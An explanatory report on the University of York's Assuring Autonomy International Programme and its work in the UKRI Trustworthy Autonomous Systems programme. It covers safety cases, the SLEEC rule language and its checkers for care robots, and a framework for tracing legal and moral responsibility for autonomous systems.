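# York's Assuring Autonomy programme and its part in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

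## What were the two programmes, and what was York's part in each?

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) and the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme were two British research programmes on robots and other machines that act without constant human direction. The University of York ran AAIP from 2018 to 2023, with most of the funding from Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that owns the ship-classification and engineering business Lloyd's Register. TAS was a national programme. The government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), began it in 2020 and divided about £33 million among many universities, including York. AAIP focused on safety, particularly how to show that such machines are safe. TAS also covered security, law, ethics and public trust. York researchers led two TAS projects and joined others, and most of this work began while AAIP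 was running.

### Autonomous systems and assurance cases

UKRI defines autonomous systems as technologies, "ranging from software algorithms to robots", that can make independent decisions under varying levels of human control and can learn and change their behaviour. This covers both driverless cars and software that recommends treatments to doctors. In a later call for proposals, UKRI (2021) put more emphasis on where these systems operate. Industry was already using them in specific, controlled conditions, but UKRI expected problems in uncontrolled conditions, where there are more people and far more things can vary.

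Tim Kelly, a York professor on the AAIP team, similarly described a loop of four steps in which the machine senses, understands, decides and acts. In *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, he counted the sensing, and the artificial intelligence behind the understanding and deciding, among the main technical challenges in showing that the machine is safe.

Safety assurance means giving other people good grounds for confidence that, for example, a care robot will not hurt the frail person it helps up from a chair. Engineers look for ways the robot could do harm, reduce the risk of each, and collect evidence that the reductions work. An assurance case sets out those grounds in order. The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* describes one as "a clear and defensible argument, supported by evidence". An assurance case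 for safety is called a safety case.

The robot's safety case might open with the claim that it is acceptably safe to help the residents of one particular home to stand. Smaller claims support this one by addressing individual hazards: the arm cannot pull harder than a set limit, it does not let go halfway, and it stops if the person sits back down. Evidence, such as force measurements or records of trials with volunteers, supports each smaller claim. A regulator can then challenge any part of the case by questioning a test or naming a hazard that the engineers missed.

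None of this proves that a system is safe. Ibrahim Habli, a York professor who works on safety-critical systems, made this point in May 2023 on Riley's podcast episode *AI & Taking Responsibility*. He said that an engineer who is asked whether a system is safe can only answer that it depends on the argument and the evidence.

Safety cases come from high-risk industries, and they are harder to make for autonomous systems for at least two reasons. First, safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on failures, such as a snapped cable or a dead sensor, but Kelly pointed out that with autonomous systems they must also assure normal functioning. The care robot could hurt someone with every part working if its software mistook a shift of weight for a wish to stand. Second, a robot that keeps learning in someone's home will, after some months, be running different software from what engineers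 tested, so their test results may no longer apply. Kelly held that classical safety processes cannot deal with this, and left open whether engineers could complete the safety argument before a system enters service or would have to keep renewing it afterwards.

### The Assuring Autonomy International Programme

AAIP grew out of a review of robotics and autonomous systems that Lloyd's Register Foundation published in October 2016. The review identified what Kelly called "white spaces" in assurance and regulation, areas where methods or rules were missing. The foundation then contracted York to work on them for five years from January 2018. It put in £10 million, and York added about £2 million for management and leadership. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* says the programme ran for six years, from 2018 to 2023, so it seems to have outlasted its original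 contract by about a year.

Published figures for AAIP's budget differ mainly because some include York's contribution and others don't. York counts both its own contribution and the foundation's, and describes a £12 million programme. Lloyd's Register Foundation, in *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, describes a £10 million partnership, which matches its own share. The foundation also gives a grant value of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, a period that includes AAIP's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. It does not break that figure down. If £10 million of it is the original AAIP contract, subtraction leaves about £3.9 million for everything else up to 2028, but this is not a published budget.

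According to the University of York's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the money paid for research at York, demonstrator projects elsewhere, and training and guidance. The research dealt with the difficulties that the care robot illustrates. One project concerned deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and engineers may have little insight into what it has learnt. Another concerned safety cases that engineers could update while a system was in use. Kelly's team also listed 14 "critical barriers to assurance". Some were technical, such as how far simulator results can stand in for real-world results. Others had as much to do with people: the handover of control between machine and operator, the investigation of accidents, and the question of how much risk is acceptable.

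The demonstrator projects took these problems into working settings. York meant other organisations to carry out a significant part of the programme, and the first five demonstrators show how widely it cast:

- assistive robots in healthcare, under Bristol Robotics
- construction machines that work together, under Volvo Construction Equipment in Sweden
- robots that share a factory floor with people, under Machining Centres Europe in Italy
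- automated management of medication, in the intensive care unit of a hospital in Derby
- autonomous road vehicles in Japan, under the safety consultancy Adelard

Kelly called the approach "bottom up". Each team would face the assurance problem in a real prototype or deployment, and what it learnt would go into a Body of Knowledge, an open collection of guidance and use cases for other developers. AAIP eventually funded 26 demonstrators.

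Training started more slowly. In 2018 York was still recruiting for it and working out what a Master's-level course should contain, with awareness sessions for senior staff as the first step. York also belonged to a European network, with research institutions in Kaiserslautern, Toulouse and Leuven, in which every student had supervisors at two institutions. By York's count, AAIP later trained more than 1,000 people and published 169 peer-reviewed papers.

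Kelly acknowledged to his audience that the programme had neither the resources nor the expertise to do the work alone, and that some of the technical problems had no known solution. He was already looking for partners among the government-funded robotics research hubs. Two years later the government created a much larger set of potential partners.

### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

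TAS grew out of the Big Ideas initiative of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds engineering and computing research. EPSRC managed the programme with money from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund, which supported research across disciplines. UKRI gave the total as £33 million when it launched the main projects in 2020 and as £33.7 million in its 2021 call, a difference that looks like rounding.

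The universities of Southampton and Nottingham ran the TAS Hub, the centre of the programme, with King's College London. The Hub was to coordinate the research and act as the programme's "shop window", according to the University of Nottingham's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS)*, which gave September 2020 as its starting date. The Nodes were research projects of about £3 million each, and each studied a single property of autonomous systems. Nottingham had expected seven Nodes, but UKRI funded six.

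York led the Node in Resilience, on systems that can cope with the unexpected and still respect human norms. The other five were as follows:

- **Functionality (Bristol).** The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Functionality, in *Project team*, gives its subject as systems that "evolve in functionality", which is to say machines whose abilities change over time.
- **Governance and Regulation (Edinburgh).** This Node worked on the practice of regulators and on legal notions of cause and liability. According to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, it also aimed to give developers tools for producing evidence of trustworthiness as they build.
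- **Security (Lancaster).** The researchers studied both the technical and the social side of keeping networked autonomous systems secure, as Cranfield University describes in *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*.
- **Trust (Heriot-Watt).** This Node's subject was people's trust in autonomous systems. Heriot-Watt University, in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, names researchers from Imperial College London and Manchester among its members.
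- **Verifiability (Leicester).** Its members developed ways to check automatically that a system does what it should. The Autonomy and Verification Network, a research group that took part, stresses checks on high-level decisions about ethics and regulations.

UKRI added a further property, responsibility, through a separate call in 2021. This was probably the seventh topic Nottingham had in mind. The resulting projects were smaller than the Nodes and began in 2022. The Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project* described Oxford's project as one of three when it won its grant. By July 2023 there were four, one each at Oxford, York, Edinburgh and Manchester. The teams met that month to agree a joint statement, which RAi UK published as the *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*.

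Lloyd's Register Foundation funded AAIP to produce guidance that developers and regulators could use, and the programme's research served that end. UKRI instead funded fundamental research, and it wanted engineers to do it together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. It reasoned that people will benefit from autonomous systems only if they trust them, and that to be trusted, the systems must work as expected, fit their legal, ethical and social setting, and be open to meaningful oversight. The University of Southampton sums up the goal as systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". For example, a care robot that never drops anyone would satisfy a safety engineer, but it could still fail by UKRI's standard if it reported a resident's private habits to relatives without asking.

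The two programmes differed mainly in emphasis. AAIP did fundamental research at York from the start, and Charlie Jeffery, York's vice-chancellor, credits it with considering ethical and societal effects as well as safety. TAS research was not only theoretical, and the York-led Node planned a testbed at each of its universities.

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme has the same initials as Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian defence research centre, so the two are easy to confuse when searching the records. The University of York's *Global collaboration to share expertise* shows that the Australian centre also collaborated with AAIP.

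### York's TAS grants

The Node in Resilience, led by York computer scientist Radu Calinescu, was York's largest TAS project. The grant paid for 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers at York, Sheffield, Lancaster, Southampton and the Open University. According to *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (University of York, 2020), the researchers would first make single systems more resilient, and then turn to groups of systems that depend on one another. York's example of such a group was a set of autonomous systems that help a patient at every step from the emergency call through hospital to long-term care at home. Much of the work went into writing social, legal and ethical norms as rules that engineers can check.

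Habli led York's other project, Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS), which applied the idea of an assurance case to the question of who is responsible for what a system does. In *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021), the University of York announced £700,000 for the project, the most that UKRI allowed for a single responsibility project.

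York was a partner in at least two more. RoboStar, a York-based team that develops notations and tools for robot software, worked in the Node in Verifiability, where Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock led the York side. RoboStar's *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems* describes the team's task as defining notations precise enough to support both proof and testing. Cavalcanti also contributed to the Node in Resilience. Richard Hawkins, who had been on the AAIP team since 2018, handled assurance in the Oxford-led responsibility project, RAILS (Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems). He worked on what happens to an assurance case when the system or its surroundings change.

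| Project and grant number | York's role | Sum | Dates | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node in Resilience, EP/V026747/1 | Lead | Over £3 million, for five universities | From 1 November 2020 | Radu Calinescu |
| AR-TAS, EP/W011239/1 | Lead | £700,000 | 30 months from 1 January 2022 | Ibrahim Habli |
| Node in Verifiability, EP/V026801/1 | Partner | £3 million, for five universities | 42 months | Mohammad Mousavi (Leicester); at York, Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock |
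| RAILS | Partner | £400,000 to £700,000 for all partners (the range in UKRI's call) | 30 months from 1 January 2022 | Lars Kunze (Oxford); at York, Richard Hawkins |

York's announcement of the Node in Resilience gives a round sum and no end date, but the Node's sister projects allow a fair guess at the exact sum and the end date. The Node in Security started on the same day, received £3,011,796 and ran until 30 April 2024, according to Cranfield University. That is 42 months, the same length that Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives for the Leicester-led Node, so the Node in Resilience very likely had the same term. AR-TAS was planned to run for 30 months from January 2022, to the end of June 2024. It may have ended later, since the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer*, a responsibility project with the same start, ran until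 31 October 2024.

The two TAS projects that York led were worth about £3.7 million in total, roughly a ninth of the TAS budget, and York shared the larger grant with four other universities. AAIP was worth more than three times as much. York also passed part of the AAIP money on to outside teams, but it chose the projects and set the direction, whereas in TAS it was one contributor among many.

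## How did the Node in Resilience turn human norms into rules a robot can be checked against?

Radu Calinescu described the Node's goal as socio-technical resilience when the University of York announced the grant. Technical resilience means that a machine adapts when, for example, a sensor fails or it meets a situation its designers did not foresee. The social part limits how it may adapt. A care robot that cannot lift a fallen resident might send live video to a remote operator. That is a sensible workaround unless the resident is undressed and never agreed to being filmed.

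The researchers called these limits SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) norms. The team included engineers, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. They promised a toolbox of methods for single systems and "systems of systems", with testbeds in health and social care, emergency response and transport. According to the University of Southampton's *REsilient Autonomous SOcio-cyber-physical ageNts (REASON)*, the machines would also have to supply "compelling evidence" that they met their technical goals and the norms. A norm such as "respect the resident's dignity" therefore had to be rewritten in a form that engineers could check.

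### From principles to rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the Node's method in five stages. Engineers list what the robot can do, and stakeholders such as lawyers, ethicists and users write rules for it. Software then checks the rules for faults. Engineers build the robot to follow the rules, and software checks the design against them. If a problem arises at any stage, the team can return to an earlier one, and if no revision solves it, they abandon the robot. Calinescu and colleagues count that as a good outcome because it keeps a robot that would violate people's norms out of use.

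The list of capabilities comes first because it determines which norms matter. A camera, for example, raises a question of privacy. Norms can also add to the list. If a robot can tell that someone is unwell, its duty of care means it needs a way to call for help.

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for turning principles into rules, using the example of a robot that helps people get dressed at home. The procedure starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, which includes justice and the avoidance of harm, and adds principles from law, professional codes and guidance on AI. For each principle, stakeholders choose a concrete proxy suited to the setting, such as the user's assent for autonomy. They then match the proxy to a capability, which for assent is the voice recognition the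 robot uses to recognise a yes or a no.

One such match gives the rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. This respects the user's autonomy, but a half-dressed user would lose their privacy. The stakeholders therefore add an exception, or defeater: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. The refusal might upset the user, so they add another exception: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains. Each addition can raise a new concern, so the stakeholders repeat the process until further work would not make them more confident in the rule.

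These rules do not give the robot any moral understanding. Townsend and colleagues do not expect to build empathy into a machine, and they rely on the people who write the rules to supply it. They also do not rank the principles in advance. Stakeholders decided that privacy overrides autonomy in one version of the curtain rule and that distress overrides privacy in the next. Another group could reasonably have stopped at the first defeater.

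### The SLEEC language

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, gave these rules a fixed grammar. A SLEEC rule has the form:

> **when** trigger **and** guard **then** response **within** time **unless** defeater

The trigger is an event, such as a fall. The guard is an optional condition that must also hold. It depends on measures, which are values the robot can look up at any moment, such as the room temperature or whether a person is nearby. The response is an event that the robot must bring about or, if it is preceded by "not", avoid. A ban always needs a time limit, since otherwise a single trigger would rule the action out permanently. A rule can also include a fallback in case the robot misses its deadline.

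A rule can have several defeaters, and the last one that applies takes precedence. In one example, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts recording. If someone is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm near a person is antisocial. If the temperature is above 35°C, it doesn't have to do either, since there is probably a fire and filming it matters more than a bystander's privacy. The lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design the language strongly preferred these chains of "unless" to the if-then-else of ordinary programming, mainly because they found the chains easier to read.

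Five experts then tried the language on the drone and on a dressing robot. They found it intuitive, although its limits on negation made them reword some rules. Of their 14 rules for the dressing robot, eight relied on capabilities it lacked. The researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine new capabilities, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in practice.

### Checking the rules against each other

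People with very different training write the rules, so the rules can clash in ways nobody intended. The York researchers and their collaborators, several of them at the University of Toronto, developed two kinds of checker.

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra (a mathematical notation for the order in which events may happen). Each "tock" marks one unit of time, so the notation can express deadlines. FDR, a model checker, explores the possible sequences of events and compares the rules two at a time. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other. For example, if one rule requires the drone's alarm within two seconds, a second rule that requires the same alarm with no deadline is redundant.

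Comparing rules in pairs misses faults that involve three or more. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives another curtain example. When a dressed user asks for open curtains, one rule requires the robot to signal at once that it will open them, and a second requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule, which allows 30 minutes from the request, is redundant given both of these rules but not given either one alone. Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, catches this because it translates the whole rule set into formulas of first-order logic and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies them.

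The same search can show whether the rules are insufficient or too restrictive. Stakeholders describe something they never want to happen, and the rules are insufficient if the tool finds a sequence in which it happens while the robot obeys every rule. They can also describe something the robot is meant to do, and the rules are too restrictive if no sequence allows it. An advantage of the process algebra is that engineers can use it to check the robot's design as well as the rules.

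Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine case studies with 233 rules. The systems included care robots, a drone that detects tree disease and software that directs patients through an emergency department. The abstract gives a total of 62 issues, but the counts by type add up to 68: 38 insufficiencies (gaps in the rules), 20 conflicts, eight redundancies and two cases of overly restrictive rules. The 68 exclude six further warnings of insufficiency that the stakeholders dismissed as false alarms. Stakeholders most often responded to the issues by adding a rule.

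The tool found these problems after the stakeholders had reviewed the rules by hand, and it took less than a minute per case study. However, the eight stakeholders who wrote the rules and judged the results were co-authors. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who developed the method, and left a controlled study for later. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an improved version of the tool, shaped by a preliminary study that also had eight stakeholders.

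### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues show both checkers at work on ALMI, a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its developers chose two tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona: helping to cook a pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or in a fire. Three of its rules, in plain words, are:

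- **R1:** At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes. If the user is busy, remind them later instead.
- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes. If the user does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes.

The exception in R3 protects autonomy, since someone who has slipped and feels fine can refuse an ambulance. But suppose that the user falls, refuses help, and a minute later the smoke alarm goes off. R2 requires a call by minute 3, and R3 forbids one until minute 4, so the robot must break a rule. This happens whenever the alarm sounds within about two minutes of the fall, because the whole of R2's two-minute window then lies inside R3's ban. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can still obey both rules by calling between minutes 4 and 5. (Calinescu and colleagues'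 commentary refers to a three-minute ban, but their table of rules has four. A three-minute ban would make the clash unavoidable only if the alarm came within about a minute.)

They resolve the clash by cutting the ban to one minute. The robot then has at least another minute to report the fire, however soon the alarm follows the fall. But the rules now also allow the robot to call for help a minute after the user refused it, even if there is no fire.

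LEGOS-SLEEC exposes a worse problem in R3: because an unconscious person cannot assent, the rule treats them like someone who has refused, and the robot does not call. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to responsive users. Their repaired rule, R3′, requires the robot to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user is responsive and does not assent, in which case it must not call for one minute.

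R3′ requires a capability that the robot did not have. The robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep-learning software to recognise a response. The checkers take the result as given, so if the software misclassified a groan as a reply, the robot could obey R3′ and still leave an injured person without help.

### Building and verifying the robot

To build the rules into the robot, engineers link each event and measure to something the machine can detect or do, and they include examples of obeying and breaking the rules in its training data. Calinescu and colleagues also propose guardrails, separate software that watches the running robot and blocks actions the rules forbid. They describe a smoke alarm taking priority over the guardrail's ban on calling. That would settle the conflict between responding to a fire and respecting a refusal more directly than a shorter ban, but the written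 rules don't include this priority.

Engineers then verify a model of the robot's software, which they draw in RoboChart, a diagram language that other tools can translate into tock-CSP. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt (2024), in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification*, connected this translation to FDR so that engineers can check a RoboChart design directly against SLEEC rules.

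Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with a hypothetical mistake, in which the designers let the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The tool returns a sequence of events that breaks R3: the robot tells the user about a meal and starts to fetch ingredients, and then the user falls. The robot abandons the ingredients three clock ticks later, and after two more it confirms the user's assent and calls for help. Each tick stands for a minute, so the call comes after five minutes, one more than R3 allows. The same design would also break R3′, because the repair did not change the four-minute limit.

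Passing the check shows only that a model of the robot follows the rules, and the real robot may behave differently. Engineers can reduce this risk by generating the robot's code automatically from the verified model. A complex design can also have more possible sequences of events than FDR can explore, and Getir Yaman and colleagues point out that FDR is not optimised for timed models. They see theorem proving, in which software constructs a logical proof instead of exploring every sequence, as a promising alternative.

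### Coping with mistaken perception

The Node also worked on perception errors, which SLEEC checks leave out. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues present DeepDECS, a method for designing the software that decides how a robot acts on a neural network's output. They acknowledge funding from both the Node and AAIP, and the University of York's *Demonstrator project publishes new method for assuring safety of autonomous systems* describes DeepDECS as the product of an AAIP demonstrator.

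Their main example is a mobile robot that may collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a neural network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The researchers first measure how far they can trust the predictions. Their tests include whether the network's confidence reaches 0.8 and whether small changes to the input would change its prediction. Predictions that pass more tests are right more often.

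Next, the method adds the error rates for each combination of test results to a Markov model, which represents the journey as a set of states with a probability for every step between them. Software then searches for controllers that give at least a 90% chance of a journey without collisions, and keeps those that engineers could not make faster without making them riskier. A robot using one of these controllers moves on when its prediction is trustworthy and is more cautious when the prediction is doubtful.

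This guarantee is a probability, and it depends on test data that resemble the robot's real surroundings. Calinescu and colleagues evaluated DeepDECS in simulations of the mobile robot and of a system that keeps drivers attentive in partly automated cars. They assumed that the network no longer learns. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to networks that change, by producing a new controller from new measurements of the updated network's errors. In principle, similar measurements could show how often a care robot misjudges whether a fallen user is responsive.

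### Promise and results

For single systems, the Node delivered a good part of its toolbox: a way to derive rules, a language for them, two checkers, a method for verifying designs, and DeepDECS. The most developed examples were in care. Feng and colleagues list ALMI as deployed, although the 2026 paper describes a prototype, and their other eight systems were designs or prototypes. The emergency-response example, a firefighting drone, was only a model. In transport, the researchers studied the driver-attention system and a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. This work is stronger evidence that the method is feasible than that it brings benefits in daily use.

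The SLEEC and DeepDECS studies offer much less on systems of systems, because they check one machine or software system at a time. The patient journey that York described in 2020 would require checking several systems together. A care robot could obey R3′ and call within four minutes, but the patient could still wait and come to harm if the ambulance dispatch system, while satisfying its own rules, put automated calls last.

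In their 2026 paper, Calinescu and colleagues concede that several problems remain even for a single robot. Stakeholders may never agree on the rules, because values such as transparency and privacy can conflict. Townsend and colleagues had already accepted that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. Both teams cite Alan Turing's view that no set of rules can cover every circumstance, and Calinescu's team calls for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. LEGOS-SLEEC helps to find gaps in the rules, but only for dangers that someone has described.

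Norms also change once a robot is in use. Its designers may not know a user's cultural preferences until the robot arrives in the home. Consent may last for days or weeks while sensors update many times a second, so engineers have to decide how often the robot should ask again. If the robot adapts its rules to the user, the earlier checks may no longer apply. Calinescu and colleagues consider how to keep the guarantees from those checks an open problem.

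### Use by other groups

Some of the work on SLEEC rules since 2024 comes from the Node's collaborators. The University of Toronto's *Real-world Use Cases Normative Requirements Repository* publishes rule sets together with the corrections stakeholders made after checking them. Marsso, Getir Yaman and colleagues taught the approach in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* at a software engineering conference in April 2025.

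More independent work comes from the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) expresses SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. This could suit a measure such as distress, for which the curtain rule has to set a sharp cutoff.

Inverardi also worked with researchers in Karlsruhe and Bergamo on rules that can change while a robot runs. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues argue that earlier SLEEC research had largely left out implementation and testing. They used Townsend and colleagues' procedure to write nine rules for a robot that guides people with diabetes through diet and exercise at a rehabilitation centre. Their software monitors the robot, compares its behaviour with a formal model of the rules and intervenes to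 keep the robot within them. Developers can add or remove rules without redesigning the rest of the robot. The software enforced the rules with negligible delay, both in simulation and on a real robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues have a SLEEC rule that suspends a training session and alerts a nurse if exercise causes physical problems, but they would handle severe problems in the robot's ordinary control software. ALMI, by contrast, uses SLEEC rules to specify when to call emergency support for someone lying on the floor.

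## How did York's responsibility project trace who is responsible for an autonomous system?

If a care robot mistakes a groan for a reply and leaves an injured person on the floor, the family will want to know who was responsible: the programmers, the manufacturer, the care home that bought the robot, or the carer on duty. York researchers had worked on this problem before TAS began. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to three features of autonomous systems. They work in surroundings nobody can fully describe, their behaviour is complex and hard to predict, and people hand decisions over to them.

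Burton and colleagues argue that these features create three gaps. The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a machine to do and what engineers can specify. Machine learning software learns from examples instead of written instructions, which seems to close this gap, but engineers must then show that it has learnt the right thing. A driverless car's software might give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, even though the two frames look identical to a human.

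The responsibility gap is a gap in moral responsibility. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing, and the makers and users of a learning machine may lack both control and understanding. However, ignorance does not excuse them if it results from their own negligence.

The liability gap concerns compensation. In English law, if a carer negligently drops a resident, the care home that employs the carer has to pay, even if the home itself did nothing wrong. A robot is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so the home has no such liability for it. The resident would have to show that the home was itself negligent, or sue the manufacturer, who is not liable for a defect that arose after the sale. If the robot keeps learning, the resident would find it very hard to show that the defect was there from the start. The resident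 may therefore bear the loss, and the home has a financial reason to replace carers with robots even if the robots are more dangerous.

Burton and colleagues proposed a law that would make users liable for their machines, much as employers are for their staff. To address the moral gap, they suggested that engineers, lawyers and other experts debate hard cases during design, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. The experts would adjust their judgements and principles until the two were consistent. This would give designers more control and understanding, but it would not settle who is responsible for what happens after the design is finished.

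### The funding call and York's plan

In its 2021 call, UKRI offered up to four grants for research on how to identify who is responsible for an autonomous system's decisions and failures. The call excluded general work on how to conduct research and innovation responsibly. Its suggested topics included causal, role, moral and liability responsibility, the same four kinds that York used in AR-TAS. *Mind the Gaps* had six authors, four of whom became investigators on the project.

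The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* separates tracing responsibility from allocating it. Tracing responsibility means following an outcome back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. Allocating it means giving people their duties in advance and working out who would be liable or morally responsible if something went wrong.

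The researchers planned work at three levels. Philosophers and lawyers would first clarify the concepts. Engineers would then adapt the methods they use to assure high-risk systems, and the team would produce a procedure that others could apply. The main output was to be a responsibility assurance case, which would show that the tracing and allocation were sufficient and complete. Habli told Riley that, like a safety case, it would fall short of proof. A case for the care robot might claim that, for each foreseeable way the robot could leave a resident without help, a named person or organisation has a duty to prevent it. Contracts and training records could serve as evidence.

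### Four kinds of responsibility

The conceptual work led to a framework that York researchers released as a preprint in 2023. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and distinguishes the possible meanings of each part.

The actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. There are seven kinds of occurrence: the decisions, actions and omissions of an AI system, those of people or institutions, and consequences such as an injury. An asterisk marks an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions, so that a diagram distinguishes a neural network's failure to recognise an obstacle from an engineer's failure to test the network.

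The kinds of responsibility come from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility further, into being the author of an outcome (attributability) and deserving blame for it (accountability).

| Kind | Meaning | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor is a cause, though perhaps not the only or main one | The actor is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the occurrence |
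| Role | The actor's role carries tasks, moral duties or legal duties | The role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with other duties |
| Legal liability | The actor faces punishment or must pay compensation | For most crimes, a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind; for negligence, a breach of a duty of care that causes harm within the scope of that duty |
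| Moral attributability | The occurrence was an exercise of the actor's free choice | The actor was a cause, could have chosen otherwise in practice and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences |
| Moral accountability | The actor deserves blame | All the conditions for attributability, plus a failure to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care |

Some kinds of responsibility are necessary for others. An actor must be a cause of an outcome to be liable for it or to be its author in the moral sense. Liability also requires a legal duty, and accountability requires a moral duty or standard. But none of these conditions is enough alone, which matters for accident investigation. NHS England has advised its investigators not to use the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that investigators can look for causes freely if they remember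 that a cause need not be at fault. Their rule that liability requires causation has exceptions, such as the care home in the earlier example, which is liable for its carer's mistake without having caused it. The rule therefore fits ordinary negligence better than liability in general.

Under this framework, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have duties, be liable or deserve blame. No legal system treats AI as a legal person. Porter and colleagues also argue that AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act differently. Under the framework, a company therefore cannot pass its moral responsibility on to its software.

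### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues apply the framework to an invented accident. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo vessel and sees that it will hit another ship unless it changes course. Before the operator can act, the connection fails and the vessel switches to autonomous mode. Rain and a layer of salt have degraded its camera images, and the neural network that combines the sensor data cannot classify the other ship in time, so the vessel does not turn. The other ship's crew expect it to follow the collision regulations and realise too late that it won't, and several of them die in the collision.

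The analysis starts with causes, including the lost connection, the signal the operator never sent, poor camera maintenance and the network's failure to classify the ship. The manufacturer's earlier decision that the collision-avoidance system was safe to install is also a cause. Porter and colleagues do not rank the causes.

Porter and colleagues then add roles, assuming that the operator, the vessel's owner, the communications provider and the manufacturers all had legal duties to prevent the failures that led to the collision, while the AI system had only tasks. It is hard to say what the manufacturers' duty required, because engineers cannot train a network for every combination of weather, waves and viewing angle. They need some standard for when they have done enough, which Porter and colleagues leave open.

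To establish liability, a lawyer would ask who breached a duty and whether the breach caused the deaths. The owner may have neglected the cameras, or the manufacturer may have given poor instructions for cleaning them. Tracing the network's failure to a particular company could be extremely complicated, so the families might prefer a claim about the cameras. In the worked example, Porter and colleagues assume that a claim against the vessel's manufacturer succeeds. They mark the other possible claims with dashed lines, and note that a gross breach of duty could also lead to a manslaughter prosecution.

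The operator and the owner differ in moral responsibility. The operator's failure to send a signal was part of the causal chain, but it is not morally attributable to them because the connection was down and they had no control over the omission. They might still be responsible for something else, such as failing to warn the other ship by other means if they had the chance. The owner could have kept the cameras clean and could have foreseen that dirty ones would make a collision more likely. The deaths are therefore plausibly attributable to the owner, who would also deserve blame if neglecting the cameras breached a moral duty.

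A real accident would be harder to analyse, because Porter and colleagues chose the facts of this one. Investigators would first have to establish who knew about the salt and who had agreed to clean it off. The framework also has no method for dividing blame between the owner and the manufacturer if both deserve some.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

The remote operator risks taking the blame because they were the last person in a position to act. Tom Lawton of Bradford Royal Infirmary and colleagues (2024) raised the same concern about doctors who use AI, and called such a person a liability sink. As Porter and colleagues explain the argument, a clinician comes at the end of a long series of decisions about how to design, buy and use the software. If the software recommends the wrong treatment and the clinician follows the recommendation, the patient will usually find it easier to sue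 the clinician than the developer. The clinician may then carry all the liability, even though the software was at fault.

Clinicians cannot avoid the risk by ignoring the software, since they may also have to answer for rejecting good advice. Lawton and colleagues later recommended that, until product liability law changes, health services use only tools that present information without recommending a treatment. This would make the clinician's role clearer, but patients would lose any benefit that direct recommendations might bring.

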